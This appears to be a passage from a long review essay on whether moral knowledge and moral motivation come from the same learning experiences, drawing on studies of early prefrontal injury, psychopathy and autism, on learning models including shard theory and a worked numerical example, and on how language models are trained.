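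The evidence that the patients lacked moral knowledge is weaker than the evidence that they behaved badly. A man who talks about prison when asked about Heinz may know that stealing is wrong but care more about prison. Both patients also made childish attempts to cover up what they had done, so they must have had some idea that other people would object. Nobody asked them whether stealing would still be wrong if there were no rule against it.

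Poor planning could also have lowered their scores, since several of the tests required them to think up solutions or consequences. Both did badly on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires moving discs between pegs in the right order. Normal intelligence doesn't rule out this explanation.

Even if both patients lacked moral knowledge, it wouldn't follow that they lacked it because they didn't care about others. They also failed to learn from wins and losses in a card game that harmed no one. Their moral knowledge and motivation may both have failed because they relied on the same damaged learning system. That would fit the shared-experience account, but it wouldn't show that either depended on the other.

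### Other cases of early injury

Age at injury doesn't fully predict how a patient will reason. The table includes three more patients alongside EVR and the two from Iowa.

| Patient | When the damage occurred | Reasoning in Kohlberg's interview |
|---|---|---|
| EVR | 35 years | Late conventional or early postconventional |
| Woman in Iowa | 15 months | Preconventional |
| Man in Iowa | 3 months | Preconventional |
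| G.K. | First week of life | Conventional (stage 3) |
| M.H. | 4 years | Preconventional (stage 1) |
| B.W. | Before birth | Preconventional |

*The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) describes two patients, G.K. and M.H. G.K. had been to prison eight times, on charges that included assault and forging his father's cheques. But he said Heinz should steal the drug because life matters more than money, and that God put people on earth to help each other. He reasoned differently about his own life. After getting a vulnerable woman pregnant, he mainly worried that her father might kill him. M.H. thought Heinz would end up in the electric chair. Her IQ was 78, so her answers may partly reflect a more general difficulty.

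Lloyd and colleagues see a trend towards more mature reasoning in people injured later. They count G.K., who was injured in the first week of his life, among those at the lowest level. On Price's account of the interview, however, he is an exception to the trend, because he could at least give a conventional moral reason.

The case of B.W. is even harder to reconcile with the idea that early damage prevents people from acquiring moral concepts. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft et al., 2011) describes B.W., a boy whose left vmPFC formed abnormally before birth. His parents noticed no behavioural problems until he was six, when he began to lie and steal. A few years later, the day after his father restrained him from hurting a sibling, B.W. crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. None of his siblings behaved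 like this.

At 13, he gave preconventional answers to Kohlberg's dilemmas. But in a written version of Turiel's task, he judged moral breaches to be worse than conventional ones, as his siblings did, especially when someone got hurt. He said it was wrong to punch someone in the face because of the pain. His reason for not breaking a playground swing was that he might get detention. (On his first attempt at the task, he had scribbled over the second page and drawn a goblin.)

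B.W. had evidently learned something about harm beyond what would get him into trouble. However, this result comes from one boy, and saying that hitting is worse than talking in class is easier than explaining why it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. His right vmPFC looked normal on scans, so he may have used it to learn the difference. He also had epilepsy, and surgeons later found abnormal cells in his left amygdala, a region involved in emotion. These conditions make it harder to attribute his conduct to the vmPFC damage alone, but they don't weaken the evidence that he knew the difference.

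The delay before his problems appeared is common. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* attributes such delays to the maturing of the brain and the growing social demands on older children. It is also possible that toddlers don't need this area much for the concern and helping that psychologists observe in them.

Not everyone with early damage develops these problems. Anderson and colleagues later reviewed all seven patients in their registry whose damage was limited to the prefrontal cortex and occurred before about age five. Five had lasting social problems but otherwise fairly normal abilities. One had both social problems and broader cognitive difficulties, and one had no significant impairment.

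### A larger comparison

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, compared eight people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) was injured at age 16 or younger with people who had the same kind of injury as adults. They also tested healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The study used 50 short scenarios, described in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral* (2014). In some, a person could benefit by breaking a moral rule, for example by lying on his CV or harming an annoying boss.

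People injured before the age of five endorsed the most of these selfish acts, followed by those injured during their school years. People injured as adults rejected nearly all of them, as healthy people did. But the patients injured early gave normal answers when, for instance, a lie would save others from physical harm. Taber-Thomas and colleagues conclude that these patients value other people's welfare but don't give it enough weight when it conflicts with their own interests. They think that when a child grabs a toy and the other child, and perhaps a parent, reacts badly, the vmPFC normally lets the child learn from the episode, so that selfish acts come to feel unpleasant.

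This is the best evidence that early injury affects moral development differently from adult injury. But eight people is a small sample, especially when divided by age. Three of the eight had head injuries, which can damage more of the brain than a scan shows.

The wording of the questions matters even more, because participants had to say whether they *would* do something. Lloyd and colleagues point out that "Would you?" is about a personal standard, while "Should you?" is about what society expects. A man who says he would harm his boss may be answering truthfully and still know that it's wrong. The early-injured patients may therefore have lacked motivation rather than knowledge. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the same patients both questions.

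Studies of injured children don't settle the matter. *Moral Reasoning in Children with Focal Brain Insults to Frontotemporal Regions* (Chiasson, Elkaim and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 children aged 8 to 16 with pictures of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to cheat at a game. The injured children gave less mature reasons and showed less empathy than healthy children of the same age and sex, but their general cognitive abilities were similar. Six of the 15 had damage in the temporal rather than the frontal lobe, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to the vmPFC. A 16-year-old girl with a tumour in her left frontal lobe reached the fourth of five stages of moral reasoning.

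### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional distinction

People with psychopathy feel little guilt or concern for others, manipulate people and persistently break rules. Researchers usually assess psychopathy in prisoners with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which they score from an interview and the prisoner's records. The condition seems to begin early in life, and most people with it have no visible brain injury. If children need normal concern for others to acquire moral concepts, psychopathic adults should lack those concepts or have distorted versions of them.

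In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), James Blair tested this with Turiel's questions. He interviewed ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic patients in British high-security hospitals about stories in which, for example, a child hits another child or talks in class. The non-psychopathic patients made the usual distinction between harm and custom, but the psychopathic patients didn't. They were also less likely to say an act was wrong because it hurt someone.

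The psychopathic offenders mistakenly said that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair had predicted the opposite mistake, that they would say hitting was fine if the teacher allowed it. He suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps in the hope of being released. If so, they had reason to call everything wrong, and their answers are a poor guide to whether they could tell moral rules from conventional ones.

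Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to pick those out, so they could not call everything wrong. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. Performance was related to IQ and to scores on some facets of psychopathy.

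The change in method also made the task easier. A prisoner who knows that half the acts belong in one pile can put the ones that hurt people there, without any view on whether a rule could make those acts acceptable. Aharoni and colleagues conclude only that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser make a bolder claim in the title of their 2010 paper, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. They gave psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people dilemmas about harming one person to save several, and all three groups judged them in much the same way. This is only partial evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong, because ordinary adults disagree about these dilemmas and can answer them without saying why anything is wrong. The claim that psychopaths don't care rests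 mainly on their diagnosis, since the experiment didn't measure how much the participants cared.

Small samples make it hard to interpret any one of these studies. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2018), by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. We would expect a much larger link if normal moral concepts depended heavily on normal concern for others. A small correlation across many people could still hide a serious deficit in the few with the most severe psychopathy, and studies that use sacrificial dilemmas may have missed a deficit that better questions would reveal.

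### Whether the knowledge is only verbal

A common objection is that psychopathic people have learned only what to say. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist who gave the classic description of psychopathy in the 1940s, thought they could use emotional words correctly without grasping what those words mean to other people. On this view, a psychopathic man knows that cruelty is wrong roughly as a man blind from birth knows that tomatoes are red. He has learned it from reliable sources and can repeat it, but his understanding is incomplete.

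The comparison with a blind man's knowledge of colour is helpful, though it can support either side. He may know a great deal about colour, including which colours clash and what a red light means, and he can work out new facts from old ones. Most people would say he knows tomatoes are red, even if he has never seen one.

Unfamiliar cases are a better test of moral understanding than familiar rules. In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (2012), Liane Young, Michael Koenigs and colleagues asked prisoners about people who had caused harm by accident or had tried to cause it and failed. Psychopathic prisoners judged the accidents more acceptable than other prisoners did. Someone who had only memorised "don't hurt people" would have no rule for these cases, so the psychopathic prisoners presumably considered what each person had intended, but they seem to have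 been less troubled that someone got hurt. This looks more like a working moral concept that gives less weight to the victim than a set of memorised phrases.

Other evidence suggests a gap in understanding. Blair's patients gave fewer reasons that referred to victims, and he reported in *Moral Reasoning and the Child with Psychopathic Tendencies* (1997) that children with psychopathic tendencies also drew a weaker distinction between harmful acts and breaches of custom. A child who knows that hitting is wrong but doesn't mention that it hurts may lack part of the knowledge, or she may know that it hurts and not think it worth mentioning. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask her directly whether the victim's pain is a reason not to hit.

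Many psychopathic people seem able to tell harm from custom, give reasons and handle new cases, and by those criteria they have moral knowledge, though their reasons may be thinner than most people's. This counts against the strong claim that a child must feel concern for others to learn moral distinctions, but not against the weaker claim that a child who feels little concern learns them more slowly, or from different evidence, such as what adults say and what she would hate to have done to her. It also doesn't show that anyone has full moral knowledge and no moral motivation, because people with high psychopathy scores still vary in how much they care, and about whom.

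### Callous-unemotional boys and autistic boys

Psychopathic people are often said to understand others well and use this to manipulate them, while autistic people are said to care about others but struggle to understand them. Alice Jones, Francesca Happé, Essi Viding and colleagues tested this contrast in *Feeling, Caring, Knowing* (2010). They compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16 in four groups: those with psychopathic tendencies (conduct problems plus callous-unemotional traits), those with conduct problems alone, autistic boys, and boys with none of these difficulties.

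The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear and less empathy for victims of aggression than the comparison boys did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they could take another person's perspective. The autistic boys had more trouble with perspective-taking but reported as much empathy for victims as the comparison boys did. Boys with conduct problems alone did not differ from the comparison group, so conduct problems by themselves were not associated with less empathy for victims.

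These results suggest that a boy can be fairly good at cognitive empathy without feeling much for a victim, or can feel for a victim despite being poor at cognitive empathy. But the boys reported their own feelings, and a boy who is proud of being tough might play down his sympathy. The groups also averaged only about two dozen boys, so the study could have missed a modest difficulty with perspective-taking in the callous boys.

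*Psychopathic Traits and Theory of Mind Task Performance* (2023) combines 42 studies with 7,463 participants and finds that people with more psychopathic traits do somewhat worse on tests of working out what others think and feel. Interpersonal and affective traits, such as manipulativeness and lack of guilt, were associated with a larger deficit than impulsive and antisocial traits. The popular image of psychopaths as expert readers of minds is therefore misleading. They may still understand people well enough to cheat them, and they may do worse on the tests partly because they don't bother to think about what others feel.

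Autistic children's moral judgements show more clearly that moral knowledge doesn't require skill at inferring what others think. In *Brief Report: Morality in the Autistic Child* (1996), Blair found that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional breaches, even if they failed standard tests of understanding that someone can hold a false belief. A child can apparently grasp that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, while finding it hard to work out what another child believes.

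*Transgressors, Victims, and Cry Babies* (2006), by Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia, ruled out the possibility that autistic children pass simply by calling an act bad whenever somebody cries. Autistic children heard about a child who cried because another child had treated him unfairly, and about a "cry baby" who had his own biscuit but cried because another child ate her own. They judged only the unfair act to be wrong. They knew that distress isn't always evidence of wrongdoing, so their judgments reflected more than a dislike of crying.

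Difficulty with mind-reading does affect some moral judgements. In *Impaired Theory of Mind for Moral Judgment in High-Functioning Autism* (2011), Joseph Moran, Young and colleagues found that autistic adults were more inclined than others to blame someone who had caused harm by accident, for example by giving a friend food that she had no reason to think was dangerous. They apparently gave too little weight to what the person believed. Psychopathic prisoners, by contrast, were more lenient about accidents than other prisoners, apparently because they gave too little weight to what happened to the victim.

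### Autistic people's concern for others

Autistic people on average find it harder to infer other people's thoughts and feelings in standard tests, but this is weak evidence about whether they care once they know that someone is upset. The idea that autistic people lack empathy comes partly from confusing these two kinds of empathy. Blair (1999) measured how much autistic children's skin conductance changed when they saw pictures of people in distress. They responded much as other children did, whereas psychopathic adults had shown a reduced response in his earlier work.

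Autistic people also differ a great deal from one another. About half have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, compared with about one in twenty other people, according to *Investigating Alexithymia in Autism* (2019). In an experiment published in 2010, Geoffrey Bird, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while someone close to them received painful stimulation. The strength of the response in the insula, a region involved in feeling pain, depended on how much alexithymia the volunteers had, not on whether they were autistic. Reduced affective empathy in some autistic people may therefore be related to alexithymia rather than to autism itself. The sample was small, but the distinction has changed how researchers interpret older findings.

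Some autistic people report feeling too much. *Reexamining Empathy in Autism* (Shalev and colleagues, 2022) analysed questionnaires from several thousand adults and found that autistic people tended to have high emotional empathy relative to their cognitive empathy. Someone who is overwhelmed by another person's distress but unsure what it is about may turn away or leave the room. An onlooker could easily mistake this for indifference, although it is closer to personal distress. Autistic and non-autistic people also misunderstand each other, which the autistic sociologist Damian Milton calls the "double empathy problem". Experiments suggest that non-autistic people are often poor at reading autistic people's expressions.

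Evidence about costly moral choices is scarcer. In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2021), Yang Hu and colleagues offered autistic and non-autistic adults money they could take only if a cause they considered bad also benefited. The autistic adults turned the money down more often, even when nobody was watching. The researchers interpreted this partly as inflexibility, which seems ungenerous. A person who gives up money in private to avoid supporting a cause she considers bad shows moral motivation by any ordinary standard, whether or not she weighs the costs as other people do.

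In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett argues that autistic people can be conscientious despite limited empathy because they care about having reasons for what they do. She concludes that concern for reasons, rather than empathy, is central to moral motivation. Her examples show that someone can be deeply moral while finding other people hard to read. But if many autistic people feel as much for others as anyone else does, the examples can't show that moral motivation develops without such feeling. To test that, researchers would need to study people who have never felt much for anyone but still do what is right when it requires a sacrifice.

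## Models of how one experience could teach both a fact and a value

When a boy snatches a toy and its owner cries, he could learn that snatching makes people cry and, at the same time, come to prefer not to do it again. Studies can show that a child has acquired both the knowledge and the preference, but researchers rarely observe the learning as it happens. Models of learning describe steps by which it could happen, and shard theory is one of the more explicit models.

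### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. By luck or with her father's help, she gets some juice into her mouth. The sugar sets off a reward circuit that her genes built. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the one that made her reach for the pouch. AI researchers call this step credit assignment. The next time a pouch is in front of her, she is more likely to grab it. This tendency is a very simple shard, Pope and Turner's word for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations.

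Meanwhile, her brain keeps predicting what she will see, hear and feel next, and learns from its errors, much as a language model learns from text. This builds a world model, her stored expectations about what follows what. Eventually she expects a pouch behind her to still be there when she can't see it. One day she turns round, finds it and drinks, and the reward strengthens the thought that made her turn. She couldn't have learned to look for hidden juice earlier, because she didn't know that juice could be hidden. Later, when she can imagine several courses of action, the shard makes her more likely to choose those she expects to end in juice.

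So she builds the value out of concepts she already has. Pope and Turner think this is also why she ends up wanting juice rather than activity in her reward circuit. She knows what juice is but has no concept of a reward circuit.

Pope and Turner posit that a baby learns facts and values from the same experiences but through different signals. Prediction error, the gap between what she expected and what happened, changes her world model, while reward changes what she wants. A pouch that falls off the table can teach her about falling without making her like or dislike it. One signal could therefore be weak while the other worked normally. If Pope and Turner are right, motivation depends partly on knowledge, since a child can't want to spare people pain before she has some concept of pain, though she could learn a great deal about pain without minding it.

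The overview *Shard Theory* places the inherited reward circuits in the subcortex, the deeper part of the brain, and much of the learning they guide in the neocortex. In CHAI's example involving other people, a friend's smile sets off a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke or see the friend. Over time, a friendship shard develops.

In moral learning, the obvious counterpart to the taste of sugar is a victim's tears. The baby who tastes sugar feels the pleasure directly, but tears are a sign of someone else's distress, and psychologists have proposed different explanations for why they should bother the child who caused them.

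### Explanation, distress and rules

Hoffman (2000), in *From Discipline to Internalization*, gives parents a large role in the development of guilt. He traces guilt to discipline encounters, in which a parent tries to change what a child is doing against the child's will, and especially to those where the child has hurt someone. These encounters are frequent. In his study of preschoolers, parents made two or three attempts per encounter on average (17 in one case), and the children complied more than 80% of the time.

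Hoffman recommended induction, which means pointing out what the child's act did to the victim, as in "He's crying because you knocked down his tower." The parent's displeasure makes the child stop and listen. The explanation draws his attention to the other boy's distress and to his own role in causing it. He already feels something when people cry, and knowing he is to blame turns this feeling into guilt. As in Kochanska's account, too much pressure would leave him too upset to take in the explanation. After many such episodes, the thought of wrecking a tower brings back some of the guilt. Hoffman added that children remember the message better than the occasion when they heard it, so it comes to seem like their own idea.

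This is the clearest case for shared experience, because one sentence gives the child a reason and directs a feeling the child already has at a new object. The sentence doesn't create the feeling, so a boy who felt nothing when others cried would learn from it only why the tower's owner was upset. In *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline* (1996), Julie Krevans and John Gibbs found that children whose parents used more induction were more empathic and more prosocial, and that empathy statistically accounted for the link with prosocial behaviour. That fits Hoffman's account, but parents may also explain more to children who listen.

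In Blair's account, a child can learn from a victim's distress without a parent stepping in. In the 1990s he proposed that people have an inborn mechanism that makes them break off an attack at signs of distress, as some animals do when an opponent submits. He later described the process as ordinary learning by association. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* summarises the later version, in which another person's distress, like a loud bang, is unpleasant without any learning. A child who hits someone and sees him cry comes to find hitting unpleasant too. The amygdala combines the information about the act and the distress.

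Blair argues that such brain systems together enable the basics of care-based morality, which concerns acts that harm others. He cites the moral/conventional distinction, which he dates to 39 months of age, as an early sign of this morality. His account predicts that if someone's brain responds weakly to others' distress, harmful acts will never come to seem bad to that person. He tested this prediction by interviewing psychopathic patients.

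Learning by association explains children's reluctance to hurt others better than it explains their judgement that hurting others is wrong. A girl's tears are just as unpleasant when she cries because she fairly lost a race, so a child who learned only by association should think that winning races is bad. The autistic children who recognised that the "cry baby" had not been wronged evidently relied on more than the sound of crying.

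*Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* reports that violent offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies showed more amygdala activity while learning which cues signalled something unpleasant, yet those cues held back their actions less. Their difficulty may therefore lie in acting on what they have learned rather than in learning it. But the cues didn't signal another person's suffering, so Blair could still be right about distress.

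*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols et al., 2016) shows how someone could learn a rule from evidence without feeling anything. Suppose a girl joins a nursery where the teacher has a rule about a shelf. A narrow rule would forbid only putting toys on the shelf, while a wider rule would also forbid walking past a toy and leaving it there. The girl sees the teacher tell off five children, all of whom had put a toy there. If the wider rule were in force and children broke it in both ways equally often, the chance that all five had put a toy there would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Under the narrow rule, it would be certain, because there is no other way to break that rule. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1, though nobody has told her the rule.

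Adults who learned invented rules from examples in Nichols's experiments drew roughly this conclusion. The researchers think children could learn in the same way that it is worse to hurt someone than to let someone get hurt, because adults mostly correct children for things they have done. Experiments with adults can't establish that three-year-olds reason like this, but the calculation shows that a learner can acquire a fairly subtle rule without sympathy.

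The girl still has no reason to follow it. Nichols had earlier argued that feeling gives some rules their special force. In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), he found that people judged a disgusting breach of etiquette, such as spitting in one's water glass at dinner, to be more serious than an ordinary one and less dependent on what the host allowed. If he is right, a child who learned rules without feeling might know exactly which acts they cover but not understand why some rules matter more than others.

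| | Hoffman | Blair | Nichols and colleagues (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the child learns from | A parent's explanation after she has hurt someone | The victim's distress | Examples of what people forbid |
| Where the motivation comes from | Empathy she already has, which becomes guilt | The unpleasantness of the distress | Something other than learning the rule |
| What a child indifferent to distress would learn | The reason, without the guilt | Little or no sense that harm is bad | The rule |

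A mother who says "We don't hit. Look, he's crying" gives her son an example of a rule, an explanation and a reason to look at the victim. All three processes could operate at once, and his later behaviour wouldn't show how much each contributed.

### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

The boy might learn from that moment to dislike hitting, or to dislike people getting hurt. Cushman (2013) connects this difference to two kinds of learning that computer scientists have studied. In model-free learning, the learner attaches a value directly to an act, based on how well it has turned out before, and keeps no record of why. In model-based learning, the learner predicts what each act will lead to and chooses the one with the best expected outcome.

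Experiments with rats illustrate the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it loses interest in food and puts it back by the lever. Under some conditions it presses again, as a model-free learner would, because pressing has acquired a value of its own. Under other conditions it doesn't, which suggests that rats can learn in both ways.

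People also seem to be averse to harmful acts themselves, apart from their outcomes. Cushman describes an experiment in which volunteers carried out pretend attacks, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. The response was stronger than in volunteers who only watched, or who made similar movements that weren't pretend attacks. In another study, people who disliked the idea of performing such acts were less willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, even when two years separated the two sets of questions. How upset they were by harmful outcomes correlated with their empathic concern, but predicted these judgements weakly at best.

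A child could likewise shrink from hitting before she can say what is wrong with it. Her brother might hold back only because he expects tears, and so hit someone he thought wouldn't mind. Only his motivation requires a world model. The first juice shard, which makes a child grab any pouch in view, is more like her aversion to hitting, so a child's earliest values may need less knowledge than the rest of the juice story suggests.

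The two kinds of learning also affect each other. Cushman cites evidence that what people are told, or see happen to others, can train the values they attach to acts. A girl whose aunt vividly describes how a bitten child screamed may become reluctant to bite without having bitten anyone. Her motivation would come from the story, and she might have learned that bites hurt from a different episode.

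### Learning what benefits someone else

If other people's distress can punish a child, their good fortune should be able to reward her. Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*. Volunteers in a brain scanner chose between symbols to win rewards for themselves, a stranger or nobody, in a game like the one that patients with vmPFC damage later played. They learned to win rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. A region deep in the front of the brain signalled prediction errors specifically when the other person stood to gain. More empathic volunteers learned faster when playing for the other person.

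Which symbol usually wins is a plain fact, and it is equally hard to learn no matter who gets the money. If people learn it faster when they care about the recipient, caring affects knowledge as well as motivation. In a study by Gueguen and colleagues, patients adjusted their choices less after unexpectedly good results when a stranger benefited than when nobody did. The simplest explanation is that people pay more attention when they care about the result.

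Faster learning isn't always better. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* reports a study of 74 people aged 9 to 21. Those with more cognitive empathy did better when playing for someone else (a correlation of 0.30) but had lower learning rates, meaning they changed their expectations less after each result (−0.26). This makes sense in a game of chance, where even the best symbol sometimes loses and a player who switches after every loss does badly. A high learning rate therefore can't serve as a simple measure of caring.

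Learning how to help may also be separate from being willing to help. Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, discuss an experiment in which Basile and colleagues removed the anterior cingulate cortex from monkeys' brains. Without it, the monkeys could no longer learn which new actions benefited others, but they still performed the helpful actions they had learned before the operation.

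How much someone minds another person's pain can change too. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, participants watched other people respond to someone's pain with a lot of empathy or very little. The participants' own ratings shifted in a way that closely matched a model of learning from prediction errors, and their brain responses to pain also changed. The researchers acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Still, a boy whose older sister shrugs when people get hurt may be learning from her how much to care.

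### A worked illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show what these models imply. A girl takes a toy from another child five times, and he cries each time.

Let *p* be how strongly she expects him to cry, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (certain). Each time he cries, she closes 30% of the gap between her expectation and certainty:

*p* becomes *p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)

Let *V* be the value she attaches to taking a toy. It moves 30% of the way towards *r*, which is how good the latest episode was for her:

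*V* becomes *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*), where *r* = 1 − 2*w*

Having the toy is worth 1 to her, and his crying takes away up to 2, depending on *w*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much his distress hurts her. Both rules have the form Cushman describes for prediction-error learning. In his example, a learner expects an act to be worth 1.3, gets 2.0, and raises the estimate to 1.5, which is also about 30% of the way to the value it received.

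In the first version of the model, *w* affects only the value. In the second, caring also directs attention, so the girl closes a fraction 0.03 + 0.3*w* of the gap in her expectation each time. That is 33% if his distress hurts her fully and 3% if it doesn't hurt her at all. Her values change the same way in both versions. Her expectations and values all start at zero.

| After episode | First version: *p*, whatever *w* is | *V* if *w* = 1 | *V* if *w* = 0 | Second version: *p* if *w* = 1 | Second version: *p* if *w* = 0 |
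|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | +0.51 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.66 | −0.66 | +0.66 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.76 | −0.76 | +0.76 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.83 | +0.83 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

In the first version of the model, a caring girl and an indifferent one learn equally well that taking toys makes people cry, but the caring girl becomes averse to taking them and the indifferent girl becomes keen on it. Their knowledge (*p*) doesn't depend on how much they care (*w*) because the rule for *p* leaves *w* out. The result therefore isn't evidence that children's knowledge is independent of their feelings. It only shows that the same episodes could teach a fact and a value without either depending on the other.

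Intermediate cases are probably more realistic. If *w* is 0.4, five episodes bring *V* to +0.17, so the girl fully expects tears, is a little bothered by them and still slightly prefers to take the toy. The four-year-old at the swing may be like this. Timing can also vary. If a caring girl's values changed by only 3% of the gap each time, *V* would be −0.14 when *p* had reached 0.83. An observer would say that she learned the fact first and acquired the motivation later, although both came from the same five episodes. Early brain injury might slow both kinds of learning, leaving *p* and *V* near zero without one failure causing the other. If children inherit different levels of *w*, their values will be partly heritable, as Byrnes told Miller.

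*V* is a model-free value because it belongs to the act. A girl who instead worked out the value of the outcome would weigh the toy against the tears she expected. Taking the toy would then be worth 1 − 2*wp*, or −0.66 for the caring girl after five episodes in the first version. If she then learned that the boy was happy to lend the toy, *p* would drop to zero and the value of taking it would immediately rise to +1. The girl with the model-free value would stay reluctant until further episodes raised *V*.

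The biggest simplification is that *p* is only an expectation of crying. A girl can be certain that her brother will cry when he loses at cards without thinking it wrong to beat him. Moral knowledge would also require something like Nichols's rules, or an explanation of why the toy was his.

### Findings that resemble each version

The first version fits the boys with psychopathic tendencies who took other people's perspectives about as well as the comparison boys but reported less empathy for victims. It also fits the prisoners who could pick out the acts that would be wrong even without a rule against them. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role*, a review, describes a similar pattern across studies, with psychopathy generally linked to weaker affective empathy but mixed findings on cognitive empathy.

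Other findings look more like the second version. Infants' concern was linked to their later knowledge of emotions, and the children with psychopathic tendencies in Blair's study distinguished less sharply between harm and custom. The modest mind-reading deficit in people with psychopathic traits also fits, especially because it was larger for traits such as lack of guilt. But according to the review of emotion recognition, cognitive deficits have more often accompanied impulsive and antisocial traits, so this pattern across traits is disputed.

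The influence might also run from attention to emotion. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* contrasts theories that trace psychopathy to a weakness in emotions such as fear with theories that trace it to attention. According to the attentional theories, psychopathic people tend to miss whatever they aren't currently focused on. A boy intent on getting a toy might hardly notice the owner's face, and so learn little from it and feel little about it. The outcome would be the same as in the second version, but the inattention would come first.

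Adults are a poor test of whether caring speeds up moral learning. In the second version, the indifferent girl would need 59 episodes to learn as much as she does from five in the first. She would probably have that many, since nothing deters her from taking toys, whereas the caring girl would soon stop. Even a very slow learner could have caught up by adulthood, so both versions allow for psychopathic prisoners who know right from wrong. The two versions should differ most in early childhood and in unfamiliar situations. To detect the difference, researchers would have to identify toddlers who show little concern, show them and other toddlers the same new events, and compare how quickly each group learns to expect the victim's distress.

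## How far the comparison extends to trained networks

Researchers can train two copies of an artificial neural network on nearly identical material and compare how the copies behave. They have run many such experiments on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can do the same with a child, for example by raising the same child a second time without any scenes in which someone cries. How far the results from language models apply to children depends on how alike the two kinds of learning are.

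### How developers train a language model

Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous amount of text, having it predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Suppose a story contains the words "She pushed him off the swing and he began to cry", and the network gives "cry" a probability of 0.2. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.6. The training program then adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly to make "cry" more likely. If the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

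A pretrained model will continue any kind of text, including cruel text, so developers follow pretraining with post-training. They first fine-tune the model on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well. Then they have the model write its own answers and reinforce those that score highly with human raters, another model or an automatic test. The sample conversations may matter more than the reinforcement. In *Value Drifts* (2025), a small Llama 3 model's stances on topics such as abortion formed during fine-tuning, and three common methods of preference training hardly changed them afterwards. But this result comes from two popular sets of preference data, and others might change the stances more.

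A girl who pushes her brother sees him cry, hears her father's voice and has her own emotional reaction within a few seconds, whereas a network processes descriptions of a great many such scenes before anyone rewards or corrects it. If the girl in the toy calculation learned in the network's order, she would update *p*, her expectation of tears, for years before changing *V*, the value she attaches to the act.

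Pope thinks the two cases are still mostly alike. He argued on AXRP that brains and language models both get most of their abilities from prediction, with a little reinforcement to direct them. He accepted that a child's reward circuits work throughout her life, and pointed to a method of mixing human preferences into pretraining as a step towards the same arrangement in language models. His description of reinforcement as a small addition is now dated. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that some developers now use about as much computing power for reinforcement as for pretraining.

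*Shard Theory* makes its claims less confidently about language models than about learners trained by reward. It also notes that many reward-trained learners influence what they learn from next. A boy who grabs toys soon has fewer playmates to learn from, but a network trained to predict text gets the same next sentence whether it predicts "cry" well or badly.

### Moral knowledge from prediction alone

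Representing who hurt whom, whether they meant to, and how people judge such things helps a network predict how a quarrel or a trial will continue. A network that couldn't distinguish an accident from an attack would get the next line of many stories wrong. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported an early sign of such representations in BERT, a Google model. One direction in BERT's internal activity separated things people think one should do from things they think one shouldn't, such as "kill people".

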